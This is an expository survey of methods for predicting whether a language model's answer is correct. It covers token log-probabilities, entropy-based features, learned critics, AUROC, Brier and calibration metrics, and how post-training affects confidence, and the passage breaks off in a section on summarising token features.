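# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from token probabilities and learned critics

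## The prediction task and how success is measured

Correctness prediction means estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be right, without access to the right answer. Language models write fluently whether or not they are correct, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide. Researchers have tried using the probabilities a model computes as it writes, and have trained second models, here called critics, to judge the first model's answers. Much of this work is called "uncertainty estimation" or "uncertainty quantification", and researchers use both terms loosely.

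### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question *q* and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. The software running the model usually draws one token at random from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step:

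*aᵢ* ~ *p*( · | *q*, *a*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁)

Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers a question with Paris twice and then London.

The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Most people work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls as the token becomes less likely. A probability of 0.9 gives −0.11, and 0.02 gives −3.91. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.45 and log-probability −0.80. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a mean log-probability of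 −0.40.

Entropy describes the distribution the token came from:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary

If four tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.17. Even when the entropy is this low, the sampled token can have a very low log-probability, because sampling sometimes picks one of the 0.01 tokens.

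### The task

Take a question *q* and an answer *a* from the target model, the language model under judgement. A grader compares *a* with a reference answer and returns a label *y*, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The aim is a score *f*(*q*, *a*) that estimates

P(*y* = 1 | *q*, *a*)

for answers that no grader has marked. Liu and colleagues define the target a little more broadly, as the expected value of a quality mark between 0 and 1, so that it also covers tasks with partial credit such as translation. They stress that the score should depend on the particular answer as well as the question, so two answers to one question can get different scores. They also stress that *f* never receives the reference answer. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, which presents a critic for closed models, add an optional input for the identity of the target model, so that the critic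 can pick up patterns particular to one model.

A predicted probability of correctness makes more sense as a statement about a group of answers than about a single answer, because a factual answer is usually already right or wrong once the question, the answer and the reference are fixed. Of all the answers that score 0.7, about 70% should be correct.

A grader labels each answer correct or incorrect, and its errors affect any measurement of how well a score predicts correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, sort graders into measures of word overlap, measures that compare numerical representations of the model's answer and a reference answer, and judge models, which are other language models that decide whether the two match. Overlap measures return a degree of similarity, so the experimenter must choose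 a cut-off for "correct". For the common ROUGE-L measure, some published evaluations use 0.5 and others try values from 0.1 to 1.0. Hayes and colleagues used exact or approximate text matching on 15 of their 20 benchmarks and a judge model on the other five, and they counted refusals and empty responses as incorrect.

### Fixed scores and critics

A fixed score is a formula that doesn't require graded answers. Mean log-probability is a typical example, based on the assumption that answers to which the model assigns higher probability are more often right. Santilli and colleagues negate the probability of the whole answer, so a higher score means more uncertainty. Other fixed scores measure how much several answers to the same question vary.

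Liu and colleagues describe how to train a critic from examples. The researcher runs the target model on questions with known answers and grades its responses. The researcher then computes features for each question and response, such as the entropy at each token, and fits the critic to predict the grade from these features. After that, the critic can score new responses without a reference answer.

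A mean log-probability of −0.40 describes how probable the text is under the model, and the formula doesn't connect it to a 40% or 67% chance that the answer is correct. A critic's output is meant as a probability of correctness, because the critic is trained on correctness labels. Training it requires graded answers, and it can also learn peculiarities of those answers.

### Ranking: AUROC

A good score puts correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the acceptance threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, and Santilli and colleagues use it as their definition. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

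AUROC = P( *f*(correct answer) > *f*(incorrect answer) )

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to run backwards.

Suppose a method gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. These form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83.

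In most evaluations, nearly all of these pairs contain answers to different questions. A high AUROC can therefore come from separating right from wrong answers to the same question (within-question discrimination) or from separating questions the target model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong (cross-question discrimination), and the AUROC alone does not show which.

### Calibration: Brier score and ECE

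AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example puts the correct answers at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and the incorrect ones at 0.30 and 0.15. The same five pairs are still in order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the new scores are far too low as probabilities. They average 0.29, while 60% of the answers are correct and the original scores averaged 0.58.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and two measures of it are common. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label:

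Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and predicting 0.5 for every answer gives exactly 0.25. In the example, the original scores have a Brier score of 0.18 and the halved ones have 0.30, which is worse than predicting 0.5 every time.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the fraction of its answers that are correct:

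ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × | average score in bin *b* − fraction correct in bin *b* |

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in the bin. Hayes and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, but our example has only five answers, so two bins split at 0.5 are enough. In the upper bin, the original scores average 0.73 and two of three answers are correct. In the lower bin, they average 0.35 and one of two is correct. Averaging the gaps between mean score and accuracy, weighted by bin size, gives an ECE of 0.10. Halving the scores puts them all in the lower bin and raises the ECE to 0.31.

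A score can have a perfect ECE without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a score that outputs 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so an uninformative score is less likely to do well on it. However, a bad Brier score is harder to interpret because it could come from poor ranking or poor calibration.

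Results from Hayes and colleagues show how much the measures can disagree on real data. They scored 1,953 held-out responses in several ways, four of which appear below. "Verbalised confidence" is the confidence the target model gives in words when asked. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to graded answers and passes every score through it.

| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
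| Verbalised confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Verbalised confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Response length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Pinocchio (critic) | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling cut the ECE of verbalised confidence by almost nine tenths but did not change its AUROC, because a curve that only rises cannot change the order of the scores. Response length has the best ECE in the table but ranks answers barely better than guessing. Pinocchio has by far the best AUROC but a worse ECE than either length or the rescaled confidence. Liu and colleagues expect better estimation to bring better calibration. That may well hold once both scores have been through a step like Platt scaling, but these figures show that it does not happen automatically. Calibration is also much easier to repair afterwards than ranking, because rescaling can fix it, while correcting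 the order of the scores requires new information about the answers.

### What the predictions are for

A system with a usable score can abstain when the score is low, or send the answer to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. It can also generate several answers to one question and keep the one that scores highest.

These uses require different properties of the scores. To check the least trustworthy tenth of its answers, a team needs only a good ordering, but to weigh costs it needs accurate probabilities. If a wrong answer costs 50, a human check costs 5, and the check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%, meaning the score is below 0.9. Under this rule, one of the five answers in the example goes unchecked with the original scores. Halving the scores leaves the AUROC the same, but all five answers are then checked, so the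 team pays for a check it did not need. Choosing among several answers to one question requires within-question discrimination, which a high AUROC pooled over many questions does not guarantee.

### Levels of access

A critic's possible inputs depend on how much of the target model its builder can see. Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the builder can read the hidden states, the vectors of internal activations that the model computes at each token. With grey-box access, the builder can see token probabilities and entropies but not hidden states. With black-box access, the builder can see only text.

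Predictors can still estimate correctness when they have access only to text. Liu and colleagues handle this black-box case by feeding the question and answer to a different, open model and using that model's hidden states and entropies. Hayes and colleagues fine-tune an open model with eight billion parameters to take the text as input and directly output the probability that the answer is correct. Neither method recovers the probabilities that the target model itself assigned.

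Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, has white-box access. Providers of closed models decide how much access users get, and by late 2026 the main providers were allowing less than before.

OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a format in which each token can come with its log-probability and a list of top alternatives with theirs. The list doesn't cover the full distribution, so someone building a critic can only approximate the entropy from it. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, so developers can still get log-probabilities from them with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer it. When OpenAI released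 Astra on 3 September, it listed the lack of log-probabilities in its *Changelog* (2026) among the changes to consider.

Documented support for log-probabilities has not always worked in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned a log-probability for the token they wrote, but three produced server errors when the user asked for two or more alternatives.

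Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer for calling Claude models with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, and the response field for them is always empty. It also doesn't return Claude's thinking, so a critic that relies on the layer receives only the final answer.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, but they later disappeared from newer models. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply said it was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, though users in a separate thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*,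 also found that requests which used to work had begun to fail. Reports on the older Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt still got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread lost them on 2.5 as well. Neither thread covers models newer than the Gemini 3 generation.

A critic that relies on token probabilities can be used only with open-weight models and a few closed ones, mostly older models or ones with reasoning switched off. A critic for GPT-6 Astra has to work from text.

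## Why a probable answer need not be a correct one

Every fixed score built on token probabilities assumes that a probable answer is usually correct. This should hold because a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and most statements of fact in that text are true. For example, far more documents name Canberra than Sydney as the capital of Australia, so a model that predicts the text well must give "Canberra" more probability.

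For an answer's probability to indicate whether it is correct, the training text has to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and the model has to learn those frequencies. The probability of the answer's wording also has to reflect the probability of the claim it makes, and later training must not have distorted the probabilities.

### The case for trusting probabilities

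The best support for the argument comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). Its theory covers base models, which have only learned to predict text. Training minimises a loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the text it sees. Suppose that on some group of questions with two possible answers, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the loss to 0.673. Training ought to find such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model's confidence should match its accuracy.

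Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that training finds these improvements, and they support this with partial proofs and experiments. The conjecture requires the model to have some estimate of its final answer before it writes anything, because it has to start shifting probability away from an answer at the first token. This is plausible for a trivia question but much less so for a long mathematical problem, where the answer depends on working the model has not yet done.

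The experiments fit this well. The team sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a small plurality of the samples.

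Base models do seem to learn the frequencies, at least for short answers, but even a calibrated model is wrong about 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. The loss also rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. If most documents on a topic repeat a misconception, the model with the lowest loss will repeat it too.

### Strings and meanings

The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured belongs to meanings. They grouped sampled answers that said the same thing, which amounts to estimating

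P(meaning *m* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *q*), summed over every answer *a* that means *m*

Token probabilities give only the individual terms of this sum. Suppose a model answers the question of who wrote *Frankenstein* with these probabilities:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | yes | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Shelley | yes | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| It was Mary Shelley | yes | 0.2 | −1.61 |
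| Lord Byron | no | 0.4 | −0.92 |

The model puts a total probability of 0.6 on the right author, but the right answer can be phrased in more ways than the wrong one. Its probability is split among those phrasings, so the most probable single string is wrong. A system that sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest probability would return Byron, even though the model's knowledge is not at fault.

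Semantic entropy is the best-known response. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as sampling several answers to the question, using a second model to judge which of them mean the same, and computing entropy over the resulting groups instead of over strings. In the *Frankenstein* example, the entropy over strings is 1.33 and the semantic entropy is 0.67. If the three right phrasings had probability 0.3 each and Byron had 0.1, the model would be putting much more probability on the right author. The entropy over strings would barely change, to 1.31, while semantic entropy would fall to 0.33.

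Semantic entropy cannot distinguish between answers to the same question, because it is calculated for the question as a whole. In the first version of the example, it is 0.67 whether the model answers "Shelley" or "Byron". The share of samples that agree with the answer does distinguish them, at 0.6 for Shelley and 0.4 for Byron, and it can be calculated from the same samples.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten samples require about ten times as much generation as one, and the second model may have to compare as many as 45 pairs of answers. Even with ten samples, an answer with probability 0.05 will be missing from all of them about 60% of the time.

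Cao and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation because it needs only one answer. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", and of tokens that begin the same word as the one the model wrote. They tested it on six open models with three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the models, it raised AUROC over the plain probability of the answer from 0.75 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, from 0.87 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and from 0.72 to 0.75 on WebQuestions. The gains are consistent but small, so for short factual answers, the splitting of probability between phrasings accounts for only a small part of plain probability's errors. The method can't merge "Mary Shelley" with "It was Mary Shelley", because they begin with unrelated tokens, and longer answers can differ in many more such ways.

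### Certainty about spelling and form

Most tokens in a long answer don't determine whether it is correct. Many finish a word, close a bracket or copy a number from the line above. Any average of token probabilities over the whole answer includes these tokens too.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how much certainty depends on the type of token. They collected about 660,000 responses from five open reasoning models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and sorted about 6.6 billion tokens by the characters in them. Only about 42% of the tokens were made of ordinary letters, and nearly all the rest were punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, or digits. The table gives averages over all models and question sets.

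| Token type | Mean entropy | Mean log-probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of words | 0.535 | −0.264 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.238 | −0.112 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.163 | −0.078 |
| Digits | 0.047 | −0.022 |

Certainty was higher for the three lower rows than for words in every model, on every question set and by all four measures Zhou and colleagues tried. Digits had low entropy even in mathematics, where a wrong digit ruins the answer. This is probably because many digits in a worked solution repeat numbers that have already appeared.

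The mix of token types can therefore change a score by itself. With the averages in the table, a response with 90% words and 10% digits would have a mean of −0.24. One with 60% words and 40% digits would have a mean of −0.17, and would look more certain only because it contains more digits.

A token's probability also depends on its position within a word. The first token of a long word largely determines which word it will be, and the rest complete the spelling. For two-token words, Zhou and colleagues found a mean entropy of 0.447 at the first token and 0.050 at the second. Mean log-probability therefore favors long names. If a model gives 0.4 to the first token of a wrong name and 0.99 to each of three more, the mean log-probability is −0.24. A wrong name consisting of one token with probability 0.4 gets −0.92, although the longer name is no more probable overall.

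Dropping the uninformative later pieces of words and numbers from the average helped for some models and question sets and hurt for others. Giving the four token types equal weight worked better. It improved the ranking of answers for most of the models, though usually by only 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC among answers to the same question. Token type adds noise to the average, but even without that noise, the average is not a strong predictor of correctness.

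### Confident errors

Better grouping or averaging can't help when a model's confidence is as high for a wrong answer as for a right one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately produced such errors. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on error-free biographies of half of them. A parameter, ρ, controlled how strongly surnames were linked to attributes. With probability ρ, a fixed rule determined an attribute from the surname. Otherwise, the researchers drew it at random from all the possible values.

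They then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the biographies, and of made-up people whose names differed only in the middle name and appeared nowhere in the training text. A detector had to distinguish the recalled answers from the invented ones.

Suppose there are 100 possible cities and the model has learned the frequencies perfectly. At ρ = 0, the model has no information about a stranger's birthplace, so it gives each city a probability of 0.01. The entropy is 4.61, which makes the guess easy to distinguish from a memorised birthplace. At ρ = 0.9, the city that goes with the surname gets a probability of 0.901 and the entropy drops to 0.78, so the guess looks much more like a memorised answer.

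Detection performance therefore fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9, although some methods worked well at ρ = 0. The drop affected scores based on token probabilities and entropy, as well as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. It also occurred when Wang and colleagues added the invented people to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained models to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. The models refused less often as ρ rose, and those with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

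The people in this test don't exist and have no birthplace, so the test separates recall from guesswork, which is not quite the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. If real people unknown to the model followed the surname rule, about 90% of its guesses at ρ = 0.9 would be correct, and a confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated. The wrong guesses would be about people who are exceptions to the rule.

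Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Nobody can set ρ in real training data, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Where this overlap was larger, models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often across ten runs. On the two smaller models, which allowed more detailed tests, most detectors did barely better than guessing on the questions with the most overlap. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which often appears alongside the phrase "computer scientist". The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Overlap is a rough stand-in for ρ, and questions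 with high overlap may differ from the others in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about cause.

If all the probabilities a model computes while writing a right answer and a wrong one are the same, any score based only on those probabilities will also be the same for both, however elaborate the formula. Suppose 100 answers share the same probabilities and 90 of them are right. The best a critic that uses only these probabilities can do is give every answer a score of 0.9, which doesn't help identify the ten errors. More training data for the critic won't change that. Only other information could, such as the text of the question, the model's hidden states or results from a search engine.

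Real answers seldom have exactly the same *z*, so a critic may still find small differences to use. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyse fully. In some regions of the input space, labels follow a pattern 99% of the time, and in the other regions they are random. A model that memorises its training examples and also generalises well will be confident throughout the patterned regions, including at points it has never seen, so any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 accepts its predictions there. The theorem extends to very wide neural networks under idealised conditions, but for the language models people actually use, it is an analogy supported by the experiments.

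### Separating uncertainty from error inside the model

Hidden states hold more information than the output probabilities do, so a model might represent "unsure" and "wrong" separately. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable. Researchers usually call these numbers features, but "components" avoids confusion with the inputs to a critic.

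Researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and measured entropy over the four answer letters. They linked a component to uncertainty if it was more active when the model was right but unsure than when it was right and confident. They linked it to error if it was more active when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. In Llama, 700 components were linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to error, and 102 to both.

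Patel and colleagues then set components to zero and ran the model again. Removing a single uncertainty component lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Removing an error component usually had almost no effect, changing accuracy by an average of −0.03 points and entropy by 0.001. From the components that passed both tests, they selected 55 whose individual removal lowered entropy without hurting accuracy, and removed all 55 together. On questions they had held back, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.91% to 63.01% and its mean entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205. In Gemma, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while entropy roughly halved. Removing random components changed almost nothing in either model.

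In a variation on this procedure, the team chose components only because their removal lowered entropy. Removing them together cut Llama's entropy by 0.60, about as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Lowering a model's entropy therefore does not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

The three-way classification is less secure. When the researchers moved the threshold between "confident" and "unsure" to the median, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only components kept their label, and most of the others joined the group that passed both tests. They also ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Ordinary entropy alone predicted correctness on MMLU slightly better (AUROC 0.805) than a classifier using three of the components that passed both tests (0.787), and classifiers using the error-only components stayed near chance. A critic with access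 to hidden states will not necessarily find a clean signal in them that an answer is wrong.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

People rarely use base models. Developers first post-train them, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction on examples of good responses. Preference training then raises the probability of responses that people or other models rate highly, and reinforcement learning rewards responses that score well, for instance on a program's check of the final answer.

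Older evidence was fairly reassuring. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, recording the probability of the answer letter. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated, but the probabilities still tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered the questions barely better than chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose with a model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.83). The paper concluded that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it, and predicted that the ranking would improve as models did. Multiple choice is a favourable test, though, because a one-letter answer can't be phrased in other ways or split across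 several tokens.

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, under which a well-calibrated model's probabilities match frequencies in the data. If the evidence available to the model makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely, a model that matches these odds writes A 60% of the time and is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always writes A is right with probability 0.60. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, and it does the same on a question where A is 95% likely. In the limit, the model would give A a probability of 1 on both questions, so its probabilities would no longer show which answer is more likely to be correct.

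In most measurements, models are less well calibrated after preference training or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse as average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident. Its explanation is that the base model's sampled responses hardly varied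 in confidence, so the training had no better-calibrated responses to reinforce.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of the stages. They put 22,267 factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B and to three successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on it. The table counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

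| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The training made confident right answers nearly four times as common, so it did not only add false confidence. But the error rate among answers with a probability above 0.95 rose from 4% to 13%. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length does not explain these changes.

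Huang and colleagues also report that post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35 across five pairs of models. The increase is consistent throughout their results, but its size is less reliable. One table lists 97 confident errors for the base Mistral-7B and another lists 63, and the tables are also inconsistent on whether post-training raised or lowered that model's accuracy.

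Sampling several answers may not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues took questions that post-trained models had confidently answered wrong and sampled ten new answers to each. For 68% of the questions, the models kept giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy then puts all the samples in one group and measures no uncertainty. They report that its AUROC is 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. It isn't clear which answers that comparison included. If most were confident, as in the resampling test, an AUROC near 0.5 would not be surprising.

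Whether post-training damages calibration seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the gaps between token probabilities as the reward and improved calibration on mathematical and multiple-choice questions without losing accuracy.

Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank answers, as they did in 2024. Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap between the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens over each response from their five reasoning models. With answers to all questions pooled, the mean AUROC was 0.80, though nearly all the pairs of answers compared came from different questions. More accurate models did not always rank answers better. Gemma 4-26B, the most accurate of the five, had an AUROC of 0.76, while Gemma 4-E4B, the least accurate, had 0.84.

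## Features computed from token probabilities

The logit gap is one way to compress a next-token distribution into a single number, and some compression is unavoidable. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens computes 750 million probabilities while writing a 5,000-token trace. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) judged it infeasible to store and process all of them, so they computed ten numbers at each token. Most critics also need the same number of inputs for every answer, so a second step summarises the token-level numbers over all or part of the answer.

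Two hypothetical answers illustrate how much these steps matter. Answer A has four tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Answer B has ten tokens, each with probability 0.85.

### Features of a single token

Here *p* is the probability of the token the model wrote, and *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ … are all the next-token probabilities in descending order. In greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable token, so *p* equals *p*₁. With random sampling, *p* can be lower.

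Most features also depend on the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens. When the written token has probability 0.9, the other four have 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. When it has probability 0.3, they have 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and when it has probability 0.85, they have 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Feature | Formula | 0.9 token (A) | 0.3 token (A) | 0.85 token (B) |
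|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log *p* | −0.11 | −1.20 | −0.16 |
| Entropy | −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| Top-two margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Logit gap to rank 5 | log *p*₁ − log *p*₅ | 4.50 | 1.10 | 3.75 |
| Self-certainty, *K* = 5 | −(1/*K*) Σ log *pᵢ* over the top *K* | 3.07 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| Top-3 mass | *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

All six features rank the same one of these tokens as most certain and the same one as least certain. They can rank other tokens differently because each is sensitive to a different part of the distribution.

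Entropy depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, while the log-probability of the written token does not. If a token has probability 0.9 and a single rival has the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If a thousand rivals share the 0.1 equally, the entropy is 1.02. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses both entropy and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the written token. The second measure is highest at *p* = 0.5 and symmetric around it, so it gives tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 the same uncertainty.

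The top-two margin is the difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. Using log-probabilities instead changes which pairs count as close. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 have the same margin as 0.11 and 0.01, but the difference in log-probability is 0.22 for the first pair and 2.40 for the second.

The logit gap extends this comparison to lower ranks. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a token before converting the scores into probabilities, and differences between logits equal differences between log-probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes sampling more random, divides every logit by the same number. This shrinks all the gaps in the same proportion, so answers ranked by mean gap stay in the same order. Zhou and colleagues chose the logit gap for their sampling method partly for this reason. Rankings by entropy or log-probability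 can change with temperature.

Self-certainty is harder to interpret, because it is high when the listed tokens have *low* probabilities. If one token dominates, the others must be improbable, and their log-probabilities are large negative numbers. With *K* = 20, the top token supplies only one of the 20 terms. Raising its probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the score by 0.005 through its own term, while lowering one other token's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a million raises the score by 0.23. Self-certainty therefore mostly measures how improbable the alternatives to the top token are. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which presents a method for filtering reasoning traces, uses the same formula under the name "token confidence".

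Top-*k* mass is the total probability of the *k* most probable tokens. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use *k* = 5. Their ten features overlap a good deal, because tail mass is one minus top-5 mass, and normalised entropy is entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is constant for any one model. They also include the sum of squared probabilities, which is 1 when one token has all the probability.

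Some related features can't be computed from token probabilities alone. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) uses a free energy, −log Σ exp(*zᵢ*), where *zᵢ* are the logits. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the free energy by 10 but leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities don't determine it.

Xiao and colleagues look for unsupported statements in hospital discharge summaries, and for this they run the model over each summary twice, with and without the patient's hospital record. The feature is the difference

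log *p*(token | record, earlier text) − log *p*(token | earlier text)

One feature is a token's log-probability when the model is given a source document, such as a medical record, minus its log-probability without the document. If a drug name has probability 0.30 with the record and 0.03 without it, the difference is 2.30. If it has probability 0.30 both times, the difference is 0, because the record didn't make the name more likely. The log-probability with the record is −1.20 in both cases. The comparison requires a source document, so it can't be used on a trivia question that a model answers from memory.

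### Sums, means and the length of the answer

The simplest scores for an answer are the sum and the mean of its tokens' log-probabilities. Other summaries are the minimum, the variance and the quantiles. The α-quantile is the log-probability that a fraction α of the tokens fall below, so α = 0 gives the minimum and α = 0.5 gives the median.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | More certain answer |
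|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.219 | 0.197 | A |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −1.520 | −1.625 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.380 | −0.163 | B |
| Minimum probability | 0.30 | 0.85 | B |
| Median probability | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| Variance of log-probability | 0.226 | 0 | B |

Answer A has the higher product only because it is shorter. This is the length bias of sums: every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to get low scores even when each token is highly probable. If B had nine tokens instead of ten, its product would be 0.232, which is higher than A's.

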